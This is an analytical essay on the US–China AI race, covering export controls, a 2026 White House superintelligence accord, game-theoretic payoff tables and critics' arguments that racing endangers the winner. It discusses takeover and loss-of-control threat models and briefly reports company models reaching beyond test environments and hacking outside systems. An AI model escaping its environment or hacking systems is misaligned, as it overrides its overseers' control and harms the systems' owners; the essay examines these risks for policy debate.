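The government loosened export controls, which is hard to explain if officials believed they were in a race for survival. The Commission had wanted tougher controls, with more staff to enforce them and a report to Congress within 30 days of any licence to sell to a blacklisted company. The Action Plan also called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. Yet in the same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a processor the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

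Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This makes sense if winning means having more customers than Huawei. If a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide who rules the world, selling the rival the scarcest ingredient is reckless. So the sales are some evidence that the officials who approved them didn't expect a contest of the kind Aschenbrenner described, whatever they said about winning. (*Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?* considers what the chips do to the gap.)

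### Wanting to win without fearing the machine

Some of the most influential advocates of winning the race say they don't believe AI poses a catastrophic risk. Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI is computer code which people own and control, and that the idea of it deciding to kill humanity is a "category error". He recommended approaching China with Ronald Reagan's strategy towards the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose."

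David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025, made a more testable argument. In August of that year he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In those narratives, one model would improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but Sacks said the leading models were converging on similar levels of performance. Two months later he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

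OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, reported by Curi and colleagues, undercuts part of that argument. Sacks could still be right that no single company will pull far ahead. But if the leaders stay close together, a country gains less by coming first, so his reason for not worrying about superintelligence is also a reason to worry less about China.

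Trump belongs with this group, at least in public. He said in September that he did not fear that AI would threaten humanity's existence and that staying ahead of China mattered most, according to Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani site citing the Russian news agency TASS.

Others, including Kuiken, speak of the danger but still oppose restraint. Vice President JD Vance has said he worries about AI but fears that China would use an American pause to overtake the US. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and founded an AI company the same year. Better evidence of misalignment might persuade Sacks, but it would do little to persuade someone who already accepts the risk and thinks China leaves the US no choice. That person would need evidence about China.

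### "We can't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the clearest official example of the second attitude, although he has little patience with people who warn of the danger. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, he argued that America could not pause because China would not. He added, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Elgan 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*).

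Taken literally, this argument means that if nothing else matters once China is ahead, no probability of losing control is high enough to justify waiting. Bessent doesn't seem to believe that. On 2 October he gave Axios a much more modest reason for keeping the lead, saying that without it America would lose leverage in negotiations with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Leverage is worth having, but losing some of it would not be a catastrophe.

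Asked in the same interview about the chief executives who wanted AI development to slow down, Bessent said "They should slow down" and compared them to Hannibal Lecter, the fictional murderer, begging somebody to stop him. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on incidents and model testing, which included no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026, a summary of his speech about the dialogue).

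Bessent's advice to the companies contradicts his argument against a pause. If American companies slowed down because they were worried, China would gain as much time as if Congress had ordered them to. A voluntary slowdown is worse in one respect, because a company that slows down alone also falls behind its American competitors.

Trump told reporters on a golf course in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins AI wins," and he used the same line in his reply to Amodei's essay. The slogan expresses the fourth premise of the racing argument, and it fits both the weak form and the strong one. Enthusiasm for winning extends beyond Trump's party. Elgan quotes the Democratic senator Chris Coons, who said more specifically that a Chinese lead would mean better Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks on American industry.

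### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The text is about a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

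1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
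4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The January 2025 order had not mentioned AI escaping control, and the Action Plan had treated control mainly as a research topic. Now, in a document he signed, the president was asking companies to watch for misalignment while they were still training a model. The change was probably a response to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

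But none of the four layers obliges a company to stop training a model that fails its checks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

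A task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the work and adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every December deadline before any auditing is done, because there is no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

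### Why the government prefers promises

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force who used to work at Andreessen's investment firm, explained the preference to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. He argued that because AI changes so quickly, fixed rules would soon be obsolete and would have unintended consequences. He also said that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win".

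The administration was less united on how much oversight it could allow and still win. Although Bessent is the official best known for saying that America can't pause, Curi reports that he and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development.

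Another of Bessent's objections to formal regulation was that if the government approved models, companies could blame it when something went wrong. He refused to let it become their "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He is partly right, since a weak licence can protect the company that holds it better than it protects the public. But a law could fix this by keeping companies liable whether or not they have a licence, and Bessent's objection wouldn't apply to such a law.

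Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to the board carry serious consequences under securities law and can achieve much of what regulation would. Directors who have read a damning audit can't easily claim ignorance later. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled. Anthropic warned them in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who have read that warning will find it hard to claim they were deceived if the risk comes true, and securities law doesn't protect people who never bought the shares.

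AI companies' record of policing themselves was not encouraging either. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A few weeks earlier, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, had said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

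The most damaging criticism, which comes from within the racing view, is that a government which sees every compulsory delay as helping China will never order anyone to use the lead for safety, however long that lead grows. That leaves the decision to companies that are racing one another. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Aschenbrenner wanted America to use its lead in that situation, but the accord provides no way to do so.

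## The critics' case that winning does not protect the winner

Failing to use a lead for safety is a mistake that a wiser government could avoid. Some critics go further and argue that even a well-run race would endanger the country that wins it. They accept most of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei believe about superintelligence, including the power it may give its owner, but see these beliefs as reasons not to race.

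Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the racing view: (1) AGI is feasible soon, (2) a country that controls it while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, (3) national security therefore depends on which country controls it, and (4) some rival is already racing or probably will. They doubt the second and fourth assumptions, but they first grant all four and argue that racing would be dangerous anyway. They also ask only whether racing serves the racer's own interests, so their argument doesn't depend on Americans caring about other countries.

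### Dangers that survive a victory

Winning directly removes one danger, that a hostile government gets superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and an American victory would not rule out any of them.

| Danger | Why it threatens the winner too |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI seizes power | The winner is the first to build a machine able to do so |
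| Somebody misuses an obedient AI | Whoever controls the winning project could turn it on their own country |
| A rival starts a war to stop the project | The country about to win is the target |
| Repeated disruptions cause a general collapse | The leader's own institutions have to absorb the changes as they come |
| People gradually hand power to AI systems | Competition rewards this even when every system obeys its owner |

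Solving alignment would address only the risk from misaligned AI. The solution would also have to work for later systems, since even if the first AGI behaved well, a more capable successor might not.

Defenders of racing can reply that an obedient superintelligence would help with the other four dangers, for instance by catching terrorists or advising governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help, but point out that democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and that a race encourages secrecy, which keeps the public from following what is happening. This is a better argument against haste than against coming first, because a country with a long lead could take its time over legislation.

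The philosophers also respond to the claim that safety research needs the most advanced models. They use a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems' capability stays below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can warn that a new system is about to cross that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop. Much of safety research consists of such tests, and they lose most of their value if the developer cannot stop. The White House accord has this weakness because it does not require anyone to halt training.

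Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers who would have had a year to study each generation of models before the next one arrives get six months. A company could make up for this by doubling its safety staff, but competition pushes it to put people and chips into capability instead (*Does a lead get spent on safety?* covers the theory and the record).

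### The trap in decisive power

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address the strong form of the fourth premise, that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power. If so, they argue, it could also defeat its makers' own armed forces if they lost control of it. The capabilities that make superintelligence more valuable to the winner would also make losing control of it more harmful.

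They argue that the same assumption makes losing control more likely. To give its owner decisive power, a superintelligence must beat the rival's army and its best AI. If progress were gradual, the rival would have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack. A decisive lead therefore probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control or check whether the old ones still work.

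The argument about severity is hard to rebut. The argument about likelihood is weaker, because it shows only that the risk is higher if superintelligence gives decisive power than if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how high the risk is. A government might still accept a risk that rose tenfold, for example from 0.1% to 1%.

Katzke and Futerman see a similar trap in the risk of war. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first, and they find only three situations in which it wouldn't. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and America has no need to hurry. It might not know how close America is, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. Or it might think it could still win, in which case the race is close and nobody has enough of a lead to slow down for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem,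 because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb it. This argument holds only if the rival would really take the risk of attacking, and the evidence on that is covered in *Would the first to superintelligence gain decisive power?*

Even if America avoided war and kept control of its AGI, a few people would command a system more powerful than any check on them. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend (see *Would an American victory keep power in democratic hands?*).

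In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name three risks: America could lose the race, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the winner's AI. The risks of defeat and war are familiar from earlier arms races. Rendall et al. add that nobody can count AI capability as inspectors count missiles, so each side might enter a crisis believing that it was stronger. A race would also encourage governments, especially those that felt they were falling behind, to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

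Aschenbrenner's plan for a settlement after victory depends on China not attacking first. Rendall and colleagues point out that America must also be able to make China accept its terms without unacceptable losses, and that the American government must care about making AI safe. They doubt that the government cares, though the September accord is some evidence that it does.

### Tegmark's suicide race

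Max Tegmark replied to Amodei's entente proposal in *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. He considers the AGI race a suicide race because he thinks people will build AGI before they learn to control it.

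Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said he would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because it would have reason to publish one. Even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner kept control. He would allow any AI tool that met national safety standards, and would forbid AGI until developers could show quantitatively that the risk was tiny. Regulators already require this of jet engine makers, whose engines must fail less than once in a million hours. He expects China and the United States to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, as they did for medicines.

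If Tegmark is right about control, racing is plainly a mistake, but his case depends on a much higher risk than the other critics' cases do. It also depends on governments sharing his estimate, since they would have no self-interested reason to adopt a burdensome standard if they didn't believe in the danger. The line between tools and AGI would be hard to enforce, because a controllable program that writes excellent code could help somebody build an uncontrollable one.

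### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Most of the argument is about which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes joint restraint best and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag as long as the other does too.

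Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn their prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing the scores. They cut the score when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, cut the lone racer's score from 4 to 3 because decisive power is uncertain, and raise the score for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because of what cooperation could achieve. A country that holds back alone still scores 0. The two philosophers chose these scores to illustrate their view, so the scores are not evidence for it.

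The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the scores from the chance of losing control. In an example using its method, a country that wins with an obedient superintelligence scores 10 and the loser scores −10. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both countries score −90. If neither builds one, both score 0. If both race, each is equally likely to come first, and the first superintelligence prevents any other.

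Suppose the chance of losing control is 5%. A country that races alone has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The country that holds back has an expected score of −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each has an expected score of −0.05 × 90 = −4.5. The American score comes first in each cell.

| 5% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
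|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. America gets 5 rather than 0 by racing if China holds back, and −4.5 rather than −14 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

Now raise the chance of losing control to 20% and leave everything else alone.

| 20% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
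|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

America now prefers to match whatever China does, which makes this a trust dilemma. If China holds back, America gets 0 by holding back and −10 by racing. If China races, America gets −18 by racing and −26 by holding back.

The switch happens where racing alone stops being worthwhile. Call the value of winning W, the size of the loss if control fails D, and the chance of losing control q. A lone racer can expect (1 − q)W − qD, while joint restraint is worth 0. Racing alone is therefore worse than joint restraint when qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which is the same as

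q > W / (W + D).

In the example, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. It falls to 1% if losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size.

### How much trust restraint needs

That formula doesn't include the harm of losing to China, because that harm doesn't arise when China holds back. The post concludes that fear of defeat can never turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still determines how much America must trust China before it will hold back.

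With a 20% chance of losing control, America should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same. At 44%, racing and holding back have the same expected score, about −14.4. If the chance of losing control is 12%, America would need to be about 81% sure that China will hold back, and at the 10% threshold it would need to be certain. If defeat by China were as bad for America as losing control, and so scored −90 instead of −10, America would need to be at least 80% sure of China even with a 20% chance of losing control. Officials who see defeat as the end of everything, as Bessent seems to, could therefore be in a trust dilemma and still race.

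*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length an objection from Hunter Ash, who calls himself about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, so each side can deter the other. Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as firing it, and that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He thinks an agreement to hold back makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". That threshold is too high for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than victory is good. But Ash is right that a country that wrongly trusts its rival may get no second chance.

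*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models a choice closer to the one Amodei describes. In the model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a careful pace and a fast one. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a careful country facing a fast one still has a 30% chance of winning. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 70. A country that speeds up alone can expect 82, minus its expected loss from the extra danger. If that loss is more than 12, the country should stay careful as long as its rival does.

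In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country should still speed up if its rival has done so, because the model assumes the danger does the same harm whether one country rushes or both do. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second fast project added more than 12 units of harm in the model, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival rushed. When the game runs over many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI still looks far away and careful work brings greater benefits in the meantime. Countries may therefore find it hardest to slow down when the danger is closest.

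### If the rival goes ahead anyway

One defence of racing is that the risk of losing control is small enough to accept. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same reasoning, they would stop if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10%.

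Whether 10% is acceptable depends on how a leader compares the outcomes. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues recall the opposite attitude in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A reader of the 2026 post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. That would raise W and the risk at which the leader would stop.

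A stronger argument for racing is that the rival might think the risk is small even if it isn't. Suppose America puts the chance of losing control at 20% and China puts it at 5%. By its own estimate, China is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever America does. America knows this, so it races too, although it believes both countries are making a terrible mistake. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which any of several parties can take a dangerous step, so the least cautious one decides for everybody.

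This is a serious difficulty for the critics, because their claim that restraint is in everybody's interest helps only if both governments believe it. But the argument also gives America a reason to tell China what it knows about the danger, since changing China's estimate of the danger would change what China does. *Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?* discusses what Chinese leaders believe.

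A superintelligence built by a careless rival would threaten Americans as much as anyone else. If China will build one whatever happens, and America would build it more safely, it seems better for America to get there first. Suppose the chance of losing control is 40% for a Chinese system and 20% for an American one. If America stays out of the race, the risk is 40%. If America joins with an even chance of winning, and the winner stops the loser's project, the risk falls to 30%.

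But that benefit would disappear if competition made each side rush and added ten points to both risks, because the average would be back at 40%. If both countries finished their systems and either one could cause the catastrophe, the risk would be 52%, assuming that the two failures are independent, because the chance that both systems stayed under control would be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. So racing a careless rival makes the world safer only if America can stop the rival's system and doesn't become careless itself.

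Rendall and colleagues suggest an easier way to deal with a careless rival, which is to share safety methods with it. No country gains when another loses control of its AI, so a country that solves an alignment problem has good reason to share the solution. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some alignment methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them could help the rival catch up.

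Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think no country is in that position, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race (see *The critics' case that talk of a race creates the race*). Leaving that question open is a large concession, since Bessent and many others in Washington claim to have that certainty.

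### The premise that decides the matter

The second premise says that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but whether winning protects the winner depends on how likely catastrophe is. Below some threshold of likelihood, a country has reason to race even if its rival holds back. Above it, racing makes sense only as insurance against a rival that won't hold back, so the argument for racing depends entirely on the third premise. A stronger belief that superintelligence would give decisive power doesn't settle the matter in favor of racing, because it raises both the value of winning and the harm from losing control.

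Many people on the racing side have estimated the chance of catastrophe, and Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more, according to the 2026 post. Anyone who accepts that figure, and thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good, should prefer joint restraint to winning. They can still support racing, but only because they don't trust China.

Amodei could also reply that the risk isn't fixed. If two more years of safety work cut it from 20% to 5%, a country more than two years ahead could get below the 10% threshold without anybody's agreement and still build AGI first. This requires the safety work to take no longer than the lead lasts, and Lifland doubts that it would.

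## The critics' case that talk of a race creates the race

American leaders may make China more likely to race by saying that it is already racing. In a trust dilemma, each side acts on what it expects the other to do, and a government that announces it must win gives its rival little reason to expect restraint. Some critics therefore think the argument for racing helps cause the rivalry it describes. America speeds up because it believes China is racing, China speeds up in response, and the original belief then looks correct even if it was mistaken at first.

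Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this possibility in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), six years before *Situational Awareness*. They treated talk of a race as a danger separate from an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, took up their distinction and argued that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection gave a similar warning in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

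The claim combines four mechanisms, each of which needs its own evidence.

- **Rivals respond.** Chinese leaders hear American statements, or see the policies that follow from them, and speed up.
- **Governments fund and deregulate.** Officials who believe in a race spend more on AI and remove rules that might slow it.
- **Companies resist rules.** Businesses that dislike a regulation say it would help China.
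- **Laboratories excuse their speed.** Each says it can't slow down because the others won't.

Only the rival's response requires anybody in Beijing to be listening. The rest could speed up American AI even if China ignored it.

### Money, rules and excuses

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer passage, in which he adds that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. He writes that many of the people promoting the story stand to gain from it through investment or looser rules.

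Altman provided an early example. In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it in a history of the lobbying. (The article's author also wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

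More defence money went to AI after the warnings about China. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China's progress should concern all Americans and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that had urged it to spend more to counter China, won large contracts. But the technology was improving so fast that the Pentagon would probably have wanted more of it anyway, so the figures don't show how much the talk of China added.

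Companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, California's proposed safety law, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the idea behind such arguments the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than anything oversight could achieve. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

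This exaggerates how well the tactic works. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He signed SB 53 a year later, and the Senate refused to block state AI laws even though supporters of the block had also invoked China. Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies: the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in order to win, and the Trump administration allowed more of them for the same reason.

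The laboratories' excuses are harder to assess because each is partly true. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy built a model in which several companies might all prefer a slower, safer race but none can easily slow down alone. If one company could convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. On this model, a company that keeps saying it won't stop until the others do is giving up a chance to slow them down. Still, the leading companies would have billions of dollars in incentives to hurry even if nobody ever mentioned a race, and the talk may ease their employees' consciences more than it affects how fast the companies move.

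### What race messages do to public opinion

A few researchers have tested how ordinary Americans respond to talk of an AI race. The most careful test appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report. Everyone in the experiment read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. In one, a security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

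Participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The call to stay ahead made little difference. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The Hawking version described the same danger without having the same effect, which is odd, and one clear result out of several comparisons could be luck. More importantly, the people who read no article had also just been told about an arms race, so the experiment compares different messages about a race and can't measure the effect of mentioning one at all.

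Many participants saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that people who favoured one always opposed the other.

An undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger effect. Respondents said whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that allowed it, then answered again after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for fast development rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. This is the most direct evidence that talk of China weakens support for regulation, but the poll had no comparison group. Some respondents may have changed their answers because the questions made the pollster's expectations obvious, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

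Even after that prompt, more people wanted limits than speed. Later polls show a similar pattern. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). But in an April 2026 survey that made voters choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

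RAND also found that people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. That worry seems to come from how Americans feel about China in general, so warnings of an AI race draw on an existing fear. None of these surveys covers the officials who set budgets and export rules, or measures how Chinese people respond to American talk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, comes closest. It found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, while Americans had no clear preference, but it did not test whether hearing about a race affected these preferences.

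### National security or human survival

Another version of the criticism is about what race talk makes people fear. Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that emergency measures seem justified. The number of deaths doesn't decide which issues are treated this way. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a power station across the border because its air pollution killed ten of the country's people a year, but many would think it reasonable to bomb the launch site of a missile that killed five.

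In a 2023 study, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to persuade the great powers of a threat to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer or AI. These attempts tended to fail when governments came to treat the issue as one of national survival. After 1945, for example, scientists argued for international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union each decided that falling behind in an arms race was the greater danger. Efforts to protect the ozone layer and ban biological weapons did better.

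One critic has used Sears's work to argue that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* encourages the same failure. By this critic's count, the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. It uses the word "existential" seven times, three of them about the race with China and only one clearly about the danger of AI to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure, since Aschenbrenner discusses that danger at length, but a reader in the Pentagon could easily conclude that the enemy is China rather than uncontrolled AI.

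Aschenbrenner plans to use part of the lead for safety work, but a government convinced that its survival depends on supremacy will not readily pause when it is winning. His success in persuading officials to race may therefore make it harder to get them to stop.

Sears's cases give this argument only moderate support. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but countries had no substitute for nuclear weapons. Governments may cooperate on the easier problems and then describe them in cooperative language. Treating AI as a security matter (securitisation) can also lead to useful precautions, such as protecting model weights from thieves. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that securitisation largely drives the comparison with the Cold War, but this finding concerns the comparison's origins rather than its effects.

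### Waking Beijing

The political commentator Richard Hanania gave the most direct warning that Aschenbrenner's essay might prompt China to compete. Accepting for the sake of argument that superintelligence was only a few years away, he argued that China had little time to notice and start a crash programme, and that the worst thing America could do was alert it. He thought a China focused on AI would make things worse whether alignment was easy or hard. If it was easy, America would have a dangerous competitor, and if it was hard, America could no longer solve the problem by slowing down alone.

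Hanania thinks governments often copy other governments instead of working out what would serve their interests. He cites China's response to the first gene-edited babies. Western scientists were outraged, and China sent the babies' creator, He Jiankui, to prison for three years. Some Americans had expected China to create a generation of genetically enhanced children, since it had no Christian objections. Hanania suspects that China would have pursued genetic enhancement if Western governments had spent twenty years calling it a matter of national security. He also traces China's communism, market reform and one-child policy to ideas from the West.

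In a podcast interview, Aschenbrenner acknowledged that publishing the essay involved a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. But Hanania thinks that if American officials adopt the essay's assumptions, Chinese officials will see what they do and follow, even if Xi Jinping never reads it. He proposed quietly tightening security at the laboratories.

Aschenbrenner replies that silence wouldn't work. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "take note" when AI began automating software engineering and companies began building trillion-dollar computing clusters, because nobody can hide changes that large. DeepSeek gives him some support, since it set out to build AGI in 2023, a year before his essay. But while better chatbots would be enough to convince Beijing that AI is important, it might get from Americans the idea that whoever gets superintelligence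 first will rule the world.

### The bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, shows how a race can continue after its cause is gone. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war and kept their research small. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that convinced them Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

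By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was still going on, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence might likewise fail to stop an American programme, because by the time it arrived the programme would have a budget and staff, and there would be other reasons to continue.

The Manhattan Project is a bad case for Hanania's remedy, though. It was about as quiet as a project that size could be, but Soviet spies still reported on it. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet programme remained fairly small until August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima, rather than anything Americans had said, made it a national priority and set off the full race.

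The "missile gap" fits the critics' account better. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, some Americans estimated that it would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, and America was well ahead. Kennedy's government still expanded its missile forces, eventually building 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union responded with a huge build-up and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. Historians think that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for being so far behind.

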